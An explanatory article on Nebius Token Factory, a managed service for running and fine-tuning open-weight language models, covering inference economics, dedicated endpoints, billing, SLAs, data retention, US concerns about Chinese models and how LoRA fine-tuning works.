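# Nebius Token Factory and the integration of Eigen AI's technology

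## What is Nebius Token Factory?

Nebius Token Factory is an online service on which companies run and adapt open-weight AI models without managing the chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under the terms of its licence. Nebius usually calls these models "open-source". The customer's software sends text to an endpoint, a network address for a particular model, and gets the model's answer back. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, sells the service mainly to firms that build products on top of models rather than making their own. Nebius (2025) listed chatbots, coding assistants, search and automated customer support among the early uses. In May 2026 the company agreed to buy Eigen AI, a start-up that makes such models run faster and more cheaply, to build its techniques into Token Factory. Techzine put the price at about $643 million.

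That is a lot to pay for better software, and the reason lies in how a language model uses a chip.

### Where the cost of an answer comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. The model writes its answer one token at a time because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

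Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it writes the rest one token at a time. In both phases, each layer of the model relates the current token to the earlier ones, an operation called attention. For every token, the layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. It compares the current token with the keys of the earlier tokens to set a weight for each, then takes a weighted average of their values. Keys and values do not change as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step adds one entry and reads all the others.

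Prefill and decode are limited by different parts of the hardware. A GPU, the type of chip on which most AI models run, does arithmetic and fetches data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long an operation takes, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains in its background on serving costs. Prefill is usually compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic takes longer, because the GPU applies each weight it fetches to every token of the prompt. Decode is usually memory-bound, meaning the fetching takes longer. To write one token for one user, the GPU fetches the weights and does only a little arithmetic with each, then has to fetch them again for the next token.

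*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the size of Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, as 140 gigabytes. If a group of GPUs can together read 10 terabytes per second from memory, reading the weights once takes 14 milliseconds. A lone user therefore cannot receive more than about 70 tokens per second, however fast the chips calculate. Halving the bytes per parameter would double this limit.

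Servers reduce the problem by batching, or decoding many users' answers together so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Each two-byte weight requires a multiplication and an addition per user, so each byte fetched supports roughly one arithmetic operation per user. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and reads 4 trillion bytes per second would therefore need about 250 users in the batch before arithmetic on the weights became the limit. Batching raises throughput, the total number of tokens per second across all users. It also tends to lower output speed, the number each user receives per second, because each step involves more work.

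The KV cache spoils part of this gain. Every user has a different one, so the GPU must read them all at every step, and this part of the work stays memory-bound at any batch size. The size of a cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention operation within a layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, which at two bytes per number makes about 330 kilobytes per token. Patel and Singh arrive at 1.3 gigabytes for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for about 128,000, a length that the original Llama 3 did not accept but later versions do. Ten users with documents that long would need about three times as much memory for their caches as for the model. Older designs, which keep separate keys and values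 for every head, fare worse: *PackKV* (2025) cites a model with only 7 billion parameters whose cache takes 50 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, against 14 gigabytes of weights.

Many recent open-weight models use a mixture-of-experts design to reduce the computation per token. A small routing component sends each token to a few blocks of parameters, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. Mixtral 8×7B, from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. All 93.4 gigabytes of weights still have to stay in memory, because the next token may go to any of the experts. In a large batch, different users' tokens go to different experts, so the GPUs still read most of the weights at each step.

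Since prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, operators of large data centres often run them on separate machines, a practice that *HyPAIC* (2026) describes as common. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests, the overhead of moving caches between machines and the scale of the system, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV cache management. In much of inference engineering, the best arrangement for one stream of requests can be a poor one for another.

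### Doing it yourself, or paying someone else

A team that wants to serve an open-weight model itself downloads the weights, usually from the public repository Hugging Face, and rents or buys GPUs with enough memory for the weights and the KV cache. It then installs free serving software such as vLLM or SGLang, which batches requests and manages the cache. That may be enough for an internal tool with a few dozen users. A popular product can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs, and then the team also needs software that starts and stops copies of the model as traffic changes, sends each request to a machine with room for it (preferably one that still holds the cache for that conversation), and raises an alarm when something fails.

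In a June 2026 interview with the podcast 20VC, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Nebius Co-Founder on AI Infrastructure Bubbles*, Nebius co-founder and chief business officer Roman Chernin argued for paying someone else to run open models. He said that a company reads that open models are ten times cheaper, downloads one, and finds that it doesn't get the expected savings without a lot of optimization. Danila Shtan, the chief technology officer, similarly said in Cerebral Valley's *Nebius is climbing the stack from compute to inference and agentic platforms* that a team that runs a newly released open model by the manual will pay about what a closed model's provider would charge.

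Both men sell the alternative, and neither gave figures for the comparison. Their claim is still plausible, because a server with small batches reads the full set of weights to serve very few users. Shtan also said that long-running software agents send the model nearly the same text at every step, and that the stored cache can cover 98% of it. A server that discards the cache has to repeat all that prefill. He added that one model, Kimi K2, can need ten times as many GPUs for one job as for another with a similar token count, because a programmer watching a screen needs answers quickly, while a research task can wait minutes for its result.

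A managed service handles this tuning, the hardware and the monitoring. It can also combine requests from many customers into larger batches on shared hardware, which a small company cannot do with its own traffic. A company with heavy, steady traffic and its own inference engineers has less to gain. Chernin says the largest AI companies want only the physical infrastructure and bring all their own software.

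Customers still have to do some of the work themselves. Chernin gave the example of Revolut, a financial technology company that was spending about 99% of its inference budget on closed models, mainly OpenAI's, when Nebius started working with it. Some of the uses Revolut had in mind were uneconomical with closed models, but it moved to open models slowly because it first had to build tests to check whether changing models made its product worse.

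### The company and its four layers

Nebius Group is what remained of Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex, after it sold its Russian business. Nasdaq halted trading in the shares after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and a Russian consortium completed a $5.4 billion purchase of the Russian assets in July 2024, according to Reuters' *Nebius set to resume Nasdaq trading after completing split from Russia's Yandex*. The parent kept several businesses outside Russia and more than 1,000 former Yandex employees. It took the name Nebius Group that August. The company scheduled its shares to resume trading on Nasdaq on 21 October (Nebius, 2024). It owns a data centre in Mäntsälä, Finland, has a GPU cluster in Paris and is building a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey. Chernin said 70% to 75% of its planned medium-term capacity is in the United States.

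Nebius' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $980.8 million, up 68% from $582.3 million in the second, according to EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). A year earlier it was $146.1 million, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), which also gives a net loss of $37.5 million for the quarter. Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026) reports that the company expects capital spending of about $27 billion in 2026 and $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, and that the AI cloud business brought in $974 million of the third-quarter revenue. The cloud figure includes both Token Factory and rented hardware, so it gives little idea of what Token Factory itself earns.

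Chernin divides what Nebius sells, or hopes to sell, into four layers. The last column of the table shows his rough estimates of how many customers each layer could have.

| Layer | What the customer gets | Unit of sale | Possible customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Physical computing capacity in bulk | Megawatts | About a dozen |
| Multi-tenant cloud | Managed computing, storage and networking, on which the customer trains or runs models | GPU hours | Hundreds |
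| Managed inference (Token Factory) | Models ready to answer requests | Tokens | Thousands |
| Agent services (planned) | A task carried out from start to finish | Tasks | Tens of thousands |

The third row also includes dedicated endpoints, which are isolated deployments that Nebius charges for by the hardware instead of by the token. The fourth row was only an idea when Chernin described it. Such a platform would choose the model for each step of a task, or ask two cheap models the same question and have a third pick the better answer. He called this "somewhat speculative".

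Nebius has a commercial reason to sell services above bare metal. Its bare-metal business depends on a few very large customers, including Meta, whose five-year contract Techzine valued at $27 billion. Chernin called the balance between such customers and everyone else one of the central questions for the business. Demand has also shifted toward inference. Shtan recalled that almost half of the company's capacity was at one point running inference, compared with 1% or 2% when the company started. That share includes customers who rent GPUs and run models themselves, so it doesn't measure use of Token Factory alone. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *Data centers, entraînement, inférence, agents IA* (2026) still described training as the main reason customers had come to Nebius.

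### From AI Studio to Token Factory

Token Factory grew out of Nebius AI Studio, which the company opened to the public in 2024 with an inference service as its first product. AI Studio offered Llama, Mistral and other open models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so developers could switch by changing a few lines of code. Customers chose between a "fast" version of a model and a cheaper "base" version for work that could wait. In its launch post, Nebius advertised results up to 4.5 times faster than competitors', but a footnote limited the comparison to the wait for the first token in Europe. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own data, was planned but not yet available.

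Nebius charged per token. In a release of 28 November 2024, Nebius (2024) quoted an analyst who put the price of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. The higher output price is consistent with how inference works, since the model processes input tokens together during prefill but generates output tokens one step at a time.

Token Factory replaced AI Studio on 5 November 2025, and Nebius moved existing users over automatically. Some later reports place the launch in 2026, as Techzine did in May of that year with "earlier this year", but Bloomberg Law's *Nebius Releases Platform to Run Open Models, Rivaling Microsoft* (2025) covered it on the day. The new service was aimed more squarely at large companies. The launch release lists:

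- dedicated endpoints that scale with traffic, with a 99.9% service-level agreement (which, measured over a year, would allow almost nine hours of downtime)
- fine-tuning, either of the whole model or through LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed
- processing in EU or US data centres without retention of customers' data
- security certifications, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001
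- single sign-on, access controls and shared billing for teams
- hosting for customers' own models, alongside families such as DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen, NVIDIA's Nemotron and OpenAI's GPT-OSS

The release also includes customers' accounts of large savings, and some of its other numbers need care. It puts the catalogue at "40+" models in the feature list and "over 60" a few lines later, without explanation; the Nebius product page *Enterprise inference for open-source AI* uses the second figure. Nebius also promises 99.9% uptime for workloads above "hundreds of millions of requests per minute". The heaviest use described in the release is by Prosus, an e-commerce group, at up to 200 billion tokens per day. That is about 139 million tokens per minute, and a single request normally involves hundreds or thousands of tokens, so Nebius may have meant tokens rather than requests.

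## How does a company run a model on it?

The quickest way is to use a model that Nebius already has running. A developer opens an account and creates an API key (a secret string that identifies the customer). As with AI Studio, a developer whose program was written for OpenAI's models then has to change only the web address, key and model name. Nebius's sample code uses OpenAI's Python library. Nebius calls this kind of access a serverless or public endpoint. It runs on hardware that many customers share, and Nebius charges by the token.

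Customers also choose the speed through the model's name. Token Factory has kept AI Studio's choice between Fast and cheaper Base versions, which Nebius now calls "flavors". To use the Fast version of Llama 3.1 8B, a customer adds "-fast" to the end of its name. The Fast version may be faster and more expensive because it processes requests in smaller batches.

Nebius decides where to process serverless requests as they come in and can change the location without notice, according to its *Public Serverless Endpoints*. This is a drawback for a business with a live product. Nebius recommends serverless endpoints for testing and non-critical work, and dedicated endpoints for anything that needs a stable region.

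### Setting up a dedicated endpoint

To set up a dedicated endpoint, the customer starts from a template, a configuration Nebius has prepared for a particular model. The template determines which flavors, GPU types and regions are available. Nebius' *Operating Dedicated Endpoint* lists the settings to fill in. The numbers and GPU type in the table come from Nebius' announcement of the feature, which describes a team deploying a 70-billion-parameter model. A replica is one copy of the model running on its own GPUs.

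| Setting | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model and flavor | A 70-billion-parameter model, Base or Fast | Selects the template |
| GPU type | H100 | Sets the speed and memory of each chip |
| GPUs per replica | 2 | Sets the memory available to each copy of the model |
| Region | `eu-north1`, `eu-west1` or `us-central1` | Fixes the place of processing |
| Minimum replicas | 2 | Keeps 4 GPUs running |
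| Maximum replicas | 8 | Limits the deployment to 16 GPUs |

The GPUs in a replica need enough memory for the model's weights and the KV cache. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes, so two have 160. If the model is Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, its weights take 140 gigabytes and leave at most 20 for the KV cache. At 330 kilobytes per token, that holds about 60,000 tokens, shared by everyone using the replica. That may be enough for short support conversations, but one long document could fill it. Storing each parameter in one byte would free another 70 gigabytes and raise the limit to about 270,000 tokens. The customer could also choose more GPUs per replica.

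The customer sends the settings through a web form or from a program. Nebius returns a routing key that identifies the new endpoint, and the customer's software puts this key in its requests in place of the model's name. The requests otherwise look the same as those to a serverless endpoint.

Nebius manages endpoints through a control plane and handles their traffic through a separate data plane, according to Nebius' *Control & Data Plane*. The control plane creates and changes endpoints, takes in uploaded weights and sets up monitoring, and it has one address for all regions. The data plane receives prompts and returns answers, and its address differs by region. A team can therefore adjust a deployment without disturbing the software that handles its traffic. A program that uses the wrong region's address, or the model's ordinary name instead of the routing key, gets a "404 Not Found" error.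 An endpoint that is not ready yet gives the same error, according to Nebius' *FAQ & Troubleshooting*, so a new customer may have to check all three causes.

A customer can later change the number of replicas, switch the endpoint off and on, or delete it. The region can't be changed, so moving from Europe to the United States means creating a new endpoint. While the endpoint runs, Nebius shows its error rate, the number of active replicas, the wait for the first token and the total response time. It gives response times as percentiles as well as averages. A 99th percentile of eight seconds, for example, means that one request in a hundred takes longer than that.

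### Bringing your own weights

A company that has adapted a model elsewhere can run it on Token Factory. The procedure depends on whether the company has a full set of weights or only an adapter, meaning the parameters that LoRA training added.

An adapter can run on shared hardware, because a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and apply different customers' adapters to it. The customer uploads an archive of up to 500 megabytes or gives a link to Hugging Face, and names the adapter's base model, which has to be on Nebius' list. Nebius then validates the files, gives the combination a name and charges for it by the token. Nebius accepts only models with text input and output.

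A company needs a dedicated endpoint to run a model from its full weights. Nebius imports the weights from Hugging Face or from its own fine-tuning service, checks them and copies them to its regions. In March 2026 dedicated endpoints accepted only full weights, but a company with an adapter could merge it into the base model with a script that Nebius supplies. According to Nebius' *Custom model weights*, running one's own weights was still in beta in May 2026 and customers had to ask for access, although the announcement presented the import system, called Custom Weights Hub, as ready for use.

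Under Nebius' *Terms of Service*, only the customer can use an uploaded model. Nebius can delete uploaded models and adapters at any time. It can also delete models that the customer fine-tuned on the service, usually with three days' notice. It is therefore safer for a company to keep its own copies.

### How far the service scales

Autoscaling adds replicas when traffic grows and removes them when it falls, within the minimum and maximum the customer sets. Nebius guarantees only the minimum. Its capacity documentation calls these replicas "non-preemptible", meaning Nebius will not take them back for another customer while the endpoint is running. Additional replicas come from a shared pool and depend on which GPUs are free, so a replica removed when traffic is low may not be available when traffic returns.

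Suppose that in the example two replicas handle ordinary traffic and the daily peak needs five. Whether the other three are available depends on how much capacity Nebius' other customers are using at that hour. A company whose peak coincides with theirs would do better to raise its minimum number of replicas and pay for the extra ones all day. New replicas also need a short warm-up, so autoscaling handles a gradual rise in traffic better than a sudden one.

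Even the minimum lasts only while the endpoint is running. If the endpoint stops, whether because the customer switches it off or because of an incident or emergency maintenance, its GPUs go back to the pool. When it restarts, it has to compete for GPUs again, and it may come back with fewer replicas or wait longer than it did when it was new. A company that turns its endpoint off at night to save money, which Nebius allows, takes this risk every morning. Customers who need to keep their capacity through a restart have to reserve GPUs through the sales team. Nebius's product page advertises an "unlimited scalability guarantee", which is hard to reconcile with these rules.

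### When billing starts and stops

For serverless endpoints, the customer pays a deposit by card, and Nebius deducts the price of tokens from it as the customer uses them. Deposits expire after a year. Larger customers can agree on other terms in an order form.

A dedicated endpoint costs money whenever it is running, whether or not requests arrive. According to Nebius' *Billing Policy*, charges begin when the endpoint has its GPUs and reaches the status "ready", and they stop when no replica is running. Nebius does not charge for time spent finding GPUs, restarting a replica or shutting the endpoint down. In the example, the two minimum replicas occupy four GPUs, which comes to 2,880 GPU hours in 30 days even if nobody uses the model. Eight replicas running for the same period would use 11,520 GPU hours.

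The policy is unclear about whether Nebius charges for an endpoint when only some of its requested replicas are running. It makes an endpoint billable as soon as one replica is running, but it also lists "partially ready" endpoints among those Nebius does not charge for. An endpoint with one of its two requested replicas running seems to fit both descriptions. It could stay in that state for hours after an outage if GPUs are scarce, so a large customer should settle the question in its contract.

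### What 99.9% uptime is worth

Nebius advertises a "99.9% SLA", or service-level agreement, a contract that compensates customers when a service misses its target. A service with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. But according to Nebius's documentation, a dedicated endpoint that a customer sets up without the sales team has no formal SLA unless a contract provides one. Nebius instead gives a historical figure, an average monthly success rate of about 99.9% of requests.

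A success rate is different from uptime. If one request in a thousand fails, the service may never have a noticeable outage. But an agent that calls the model 100 times to finish a job has an almost 10% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of at least one failure, assuming failures are independent. Retrying failed requests automatically removes most of this problem, but does little about a 43-minute outage.

Under the standard Terms of Service, Nebius provides the service "as is". It doesn't commit to uninterrupted service or any particular speed, and it offers no compensation if the service is interrupted or slow. Its total liability is limited to the greater of $500 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. The Terms incorporate a data processing agreement and a guideline on US health data, but no service level agreement (SLA).

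Nebius has an SLA for its wider cloud business, but it belongs to a different contract and covers only the services that Nebius lists for it. The Token Factory Terms do not mention it. Still, the version in force since 2 November 2026 gives an idea of what a negotiated agreement might contain. Under Nebius' *Service Level Agreement*, compensation is a discount on future bills and cannot exceed what the customer paid for the affected service in that period. Customers have 14 days after the period ends to claim it. Up to eight hours of emergency work and maintenance on individual machines do not count as downtime, which is eleven times the 43 minutes that 99.9% uptime would allow in a month. Upgrades of a whole cluster do not count if Nebius announces them 30 days ahead.

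The definition of failure matters just as much. For rented virtual machines, Nebius counts a missing GPU or a lost network connection as downtime, but not an error in the model or the software around it. That is reasonable when the customer runs that software, but inference customers pay Nebius to run it, so a useful SLA for Token Factory would also have to cover failed and very slow answers.

### Where prompts and answers go

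The launch release advertised zero data retention, but customers have to switch it on. By default, Nebius may store prompts and answers, and it keeps them in Finland regardless of where they were processed. It uses them for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass.

Nebius contradicts itself about whether it trains models on the stored text. In its *Legal Quick Guide*, a plain-language summary for customers, it says it does not use their content to train any model. In its Terms of Service, it says it collects inputs and outputs to train the small models for speculative decoding, and its privacy policy agrees with the Terms. The Terms prevail over the guide, so customers should assume the training takes place.

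Nebius owns the draft models. It can use them only for speculative decoding, but the Terms don't limit them to requests from the customer whose text trained them. The risk of leaking that text is smaller than if Nebius trained a chatbot on it, because the large model checks every guess before the user sees it. A bank or a hospital may still not want its documents in the training data.

An administrator can turn on zero data retention from the account's profile page, and the setting applies to all of the organization's projects and endpoints. Nebius then keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, though it warns that the service may become slower. The setting does not cover account and billing details. Under separate rules for fine-tuning, Nebius stores the datasets and the resulting models in the EU, even for American customers whose training jobs run in the United States.

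Only a dedicated endpoint has a guaranteed location. The region the customer chooses is binding under the data processing agreement, and Nebius does not send requests elsewhere even when that region is overloaded or has an outage. A company that wants a backup has to run a second endpoint in another region and redirect its traffic itself. Even when data is processed in the EU, Nebius companies in the United States, Israel or Serbia may need access to personal data for maintenance and support. Standard EU contract clauses govern these transfers.

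### Who has access, and who checks

A large company also has to decide which employees can create endpoints, see data or spend money. Token Factory divides an organization into projects and its users into groups, and administrators assign permissions to them. Single sign-on lets employees log in with their company accounts, so the company doesn't have to manage separate passwords. At launch, Nebius also promised "clear audit trails", meaning records of who did what. Its documentation has pages on groups, projects and single sign-on but none on audit trails, so a buyer should ask what the audit trails record and how to export them.

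Nebius holds ISO 27001 certification for information security and ISO 27701 certification for privacy management. It also has a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over months. Customers can request the audit reports, some of which require a confidentiality agreement. They can also commission an independent audit once a year with 30 days' notice. Nebius offers support for complying with HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law. Other companies, some outside the Nebius group, handle parts of the service, and Nebius gives 15 days' notice before it adds or replaces one.

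The Terms forbid customers to use Token Factory for military purposes, surveillance or biometric processing, or in systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, a category that includes much of the software for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. They also prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking", which could discourage customers from publishing their own tests.

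### The catalogue and its Chinese models

Of the 60 or more models that Nebius advertises, its product page featured these seven in April 2026:

| Model | Developer | Country | Longest context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI | United States | 131,000 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Nous Research | United States | 128,000 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | Moonshot AI | China | 131,000 |
| GLM-4.5 | Zhipu AI | China | 128,000 |
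| Qwen3-Coder-480B | Alibaba | China | 262,000 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | China | 262,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | China | 164,000 |

All seven came out in 2025, and open models become outdated quickly, so the current list on the site is a better guide for choosing one. The service can also interpret and generate images, and turn text into the lists of numbers that search systems compare. Customers can ask Nebius to add a model they cannot find. Each model has its own licence, and the customer is responsible for complying with it.

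Five of the seven are Chinese, and American politicians have started to object to such models. On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee, published a report on them and made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that these include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an American programme to develop open-weight models, a standard for documenting where a model comes from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the AI components in a product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the ban would also cover the government's own systems, with a narrow process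 for waivers.

These proposals are not yet binding, but a narrower ban is already in place. The Department of Homeland Security has ordered DeepSeek's technology removed from the IT systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

In their foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) attributed the spread of Chinese models to low cost, freedom to adapt them and performance that competes with leading American systems. American developers offer little to match this combination. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, and that Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that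 handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Airbnb's models run on a service provider's servers in the United States, much as they would on an American dedicated endpoint at Nebius. The committees accepted that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. It does not change how a model behaves. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, and such a flaw would remain wherever the model was hosted. The report also cites testers who found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools, and that removing most of its safeguards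 costs an estimated $4,400. Attackers can download those weights whether or not American companies use them.

Dependence is another concern, though the evidence is mixed. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. On Token Factory, changing models can be as simple as creating an endpoint from another template. Testing whether the product still works as well takes longer, as Revolut found when it moved away from closed models.

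A company that sells to the federal government would also have to check more than the developer's name in a catalogue, because a model may be built on another developer's base model. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model of its coding tool Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

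## How does a customer train a model on its own data there?

Token Factory lets customers train a finished model further, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's model, though on a smaller scale. The most common form of this further training, called post-training, is supervised fine-tuning. The customer supplies prompts and the answers it wants, and the service adjusts the model's weights until it gives similar answers.

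Fine-tuning is most useful when a company wants the same behaviour every time, such as support replies in a fixed format, and prompt instructions either don't achieve it or have grown too long to send with every request. It is a poor way to teach a model facts that change often, since each change requires retraining.

### Preparing the examples

The customer puts the examples in a text file, one per line. Each example is usually a conversation that ends with the answer the model should learn to give. The conversation can include calls to outside tools, such as a weather service, so the model learns when to call a tool and how to use the result. Nebius' *Dataset formats for fine-tuning* also lists pairs of prompts and answers, plain text, and data the customer has already converted into tokens as accepted formats. A file can be up to 50 gigabytes.

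Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model* suggests using 80% to 90% of the examples for training and the rest for validation, which tests the model on examples it hasn't trained on. The customer also sets a maximum example length, which is 8,192 tokens by default. Nebius recommends the smallest maximum that covers 95% to 99% of the examples, because longer examples need more memory and computation. Examples over the maximum cause an error, so the customer has to shorten or remove them before training.

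A company with a live product may already have much of the raw material for training in its stored prompts and answers. Data Lab, a workspace within Token Factory, turns these into datasets, and customers can filter them with database queries. It can also read files from a company's own online storage without making another copy of the raw data, according to Nebius' *Data Lab*. But logged answers include the model's mistakes, so somebody still has to pick out the good answers and correct the bad ones, or the new model will learn the same errors.

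Companies that switched on zero data retention have no logs to import, according to Nebius' *Datasets*. They can instead record conversations on their own systems and upload a selection.

### Running the job and choosing a checkpoint

The customer uploads the files, chooses a base model and starts the job from the website or a short program. The service checks the files, waits for free GPUs and begins training. For each example, it measures how much probability the model gave to each correct next token. The average penalty, called the loss, is

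loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(correct token | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens that count. After each batch, by default eight examples, the service changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It goes through the whole dataset three times unless the customer chooses another number. Without packing, which combines short examples into longer sequences, 1,000 examples would give 125 updates per pass and 375 in all.

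During training, the service saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, along with each one's loss on the training and validation examples. A sample result in Nebius' guide has a training loss of 2.01 and a validation loss of 2.32. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these correspond to typical probabilities of about 13% and 10% for the correct token. A small gap like this is normal. Nebius recommends the last checkpoint by default, but if the validation loss starts rising while the training loss keeps falling, the model is memorizing its examples and an earlier checkpoint is probably better.

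Loss is only a rough guide to quality. A model can assign high probability to most of a legal answer and still get the most important word wrong. The customer therefore needs its own test, with questions outside the training data and a way to grade the answers. It should also run the original model on this test. Databricks, which sells a similar service, recommends fewer training passes if a model becomes much worse at tasks outside its training data or copies its examples word for word.

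The sample Python program in Nebius' guide has a reversed condition in its waiting loop, so it stops waiting while the job is still running and waits forever if the job has already finished.

### Putting the result to work

Customers can download the checkpoints and run them elsewhere. To run one on Token Factory, they now need a dedicated endpoint. Per-token hosting of LoRA adapters ended on 13 April 2026, according to Nebius' *Model deprecation info* (2026), so customers with an adapter have to merge it into the base model first.

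The same notice ended image generation and withdrew 28 text models or model versions from the shared service, including all five Chinese models featured on that April's product page. This gives companies another reason to keep their own copies of model weights, even for models they never fine-tune.

### How LoRA works

A language model consists largely of matrices, rectangular grids of numbers by which it multiplies its intermediate results. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The adapted model uses

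W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, so LoRA trains only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16,777,216 in the original matrix. Every adjustment to W then has to be a combination of 16 patterns, which limits what the model can learn but is usually enough to teach a style, a format or a narrow task. Nebius allows ranks from 8 to 128, and at 128 LoRA trains 6.25% as many numbers as the original matrix contains. A separate setting, alpha, controls how strongly BA affects the model. The usual implementation multiplies BA by alpha divided by r.

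LoRA's main advantage during training is that it needs less memory. The widely used Adam method stores three extra numbers for every parameter it trains, a gradient (the direction of the next change) and two running averages based on past gradients. At two bytes per number, full fine-tuning of a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 560 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the weights alone. LoRA needs the extra numbers only for B and A. This estimate is consistent with NVIDIA's guidelines for its own training software. *Understanding NeMo Customizer* recommends eight 80-gigabyte GPUs for full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model and two for LoRA. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it recommends four for full fine-tuning and one for LoRA.

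Full fine-tuning is worth its cost when the model has a lot to learn and the customer has enough examples, as with a language or programming environment that the base model handles poorly. The customer can check this inexpensively by starting with LoRA and raising the rank. If results on the customer's test are still improving at the highest rank, full fine-tuning may add more. With only a few hundred examples, full fine-tuning is more likely to overfit.

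Full fine-tuning is the default on Token Factory, so a customer who wants LoRA has to switch it on. Since April, LoRA no longer makes the finished model cheaper to run there, because once merged, an adapted model takes up as much memory as a fully fine-tuned one. LoRA's remaining advantage is cheaper training, and how much the customer saves depends on Nebius' prices. When fine-tuning started on AI Studio, Nebius charged for the tokens processed in training, according to its *Make AI work for you*. Its January 2026 price list, *Token Factory pricing*, has no training prices.

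### Which models customers can train

On 24 November 2026, Nebius listed 47 models for fine-tuning, 33 of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. All accept examples of up to 131,072 tokens.

| Developer | Models | Parameters | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.5 to 480 billion | LoRA or full |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | Full only |
| Meta | Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | 1 to 70 billion | LoRA or full |
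| OpenAI | GPT-OSS | 20 and 120 billion | LoRA or full |
| Google | Gemma 4 | Up to 31 billion | Full only |

The list does not include the newest large Chinese models. Nebius still named DeepSeek V3 and V4 on this page a month earlier but had removed them by late November. The list also has no Kimi or GLM models, while its rival Together AI advertises training for both families. Nebius trains the GPT-OSS models with 16 bits per parameter, so customers who want the compact four-bit format in which OpenAI released them have to convert the result.

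### A legal assistant for a few cents

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Legal Tech*, Lamba trained a model to answer questions about UK legislation, once on Token Factory and once on a rented Nebius GPU. The dataset had about 160 questions and answers. A cleaning program repaired 12 and dropped two. On Token Factory, Lamba trained Llama 3.1 8B using LoRA at rank 16, with four passes through the data, and estimated the training cost at one to five cents. The core program took about 50 lines of code on Token Factory and about 600 on the rented GPU. Getting to the first answer on the rented GPU took 47 minutes and cost about $1.96.

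This is good evidence that the service is easy to use, but it provides very little evidence about whether the training worked, because Lamba reports no accuracy test of either model. The comparison also used different base models, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times higher on the rented GPU.

The Token Factory run may have changed the model very little. The one example Lamba prints has about 60 words, or 80 tokens. If it is typical, the 158 examples come to about 13,000 tokens. Lamba had packing switched on, and at the default length all the examples would fit into two packed sequences. If the batch size of eight counts packed sequences, as is usual, the model was updated once per pass and only four times in the whole job. With such a low learning rate, the result would be almost the same as the original Llama. Databricks advises using at least as many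 tokens as the model can read at once. For a similar Llama model, that is 131,072 tokens, about ten times what Lamba seems to have had.

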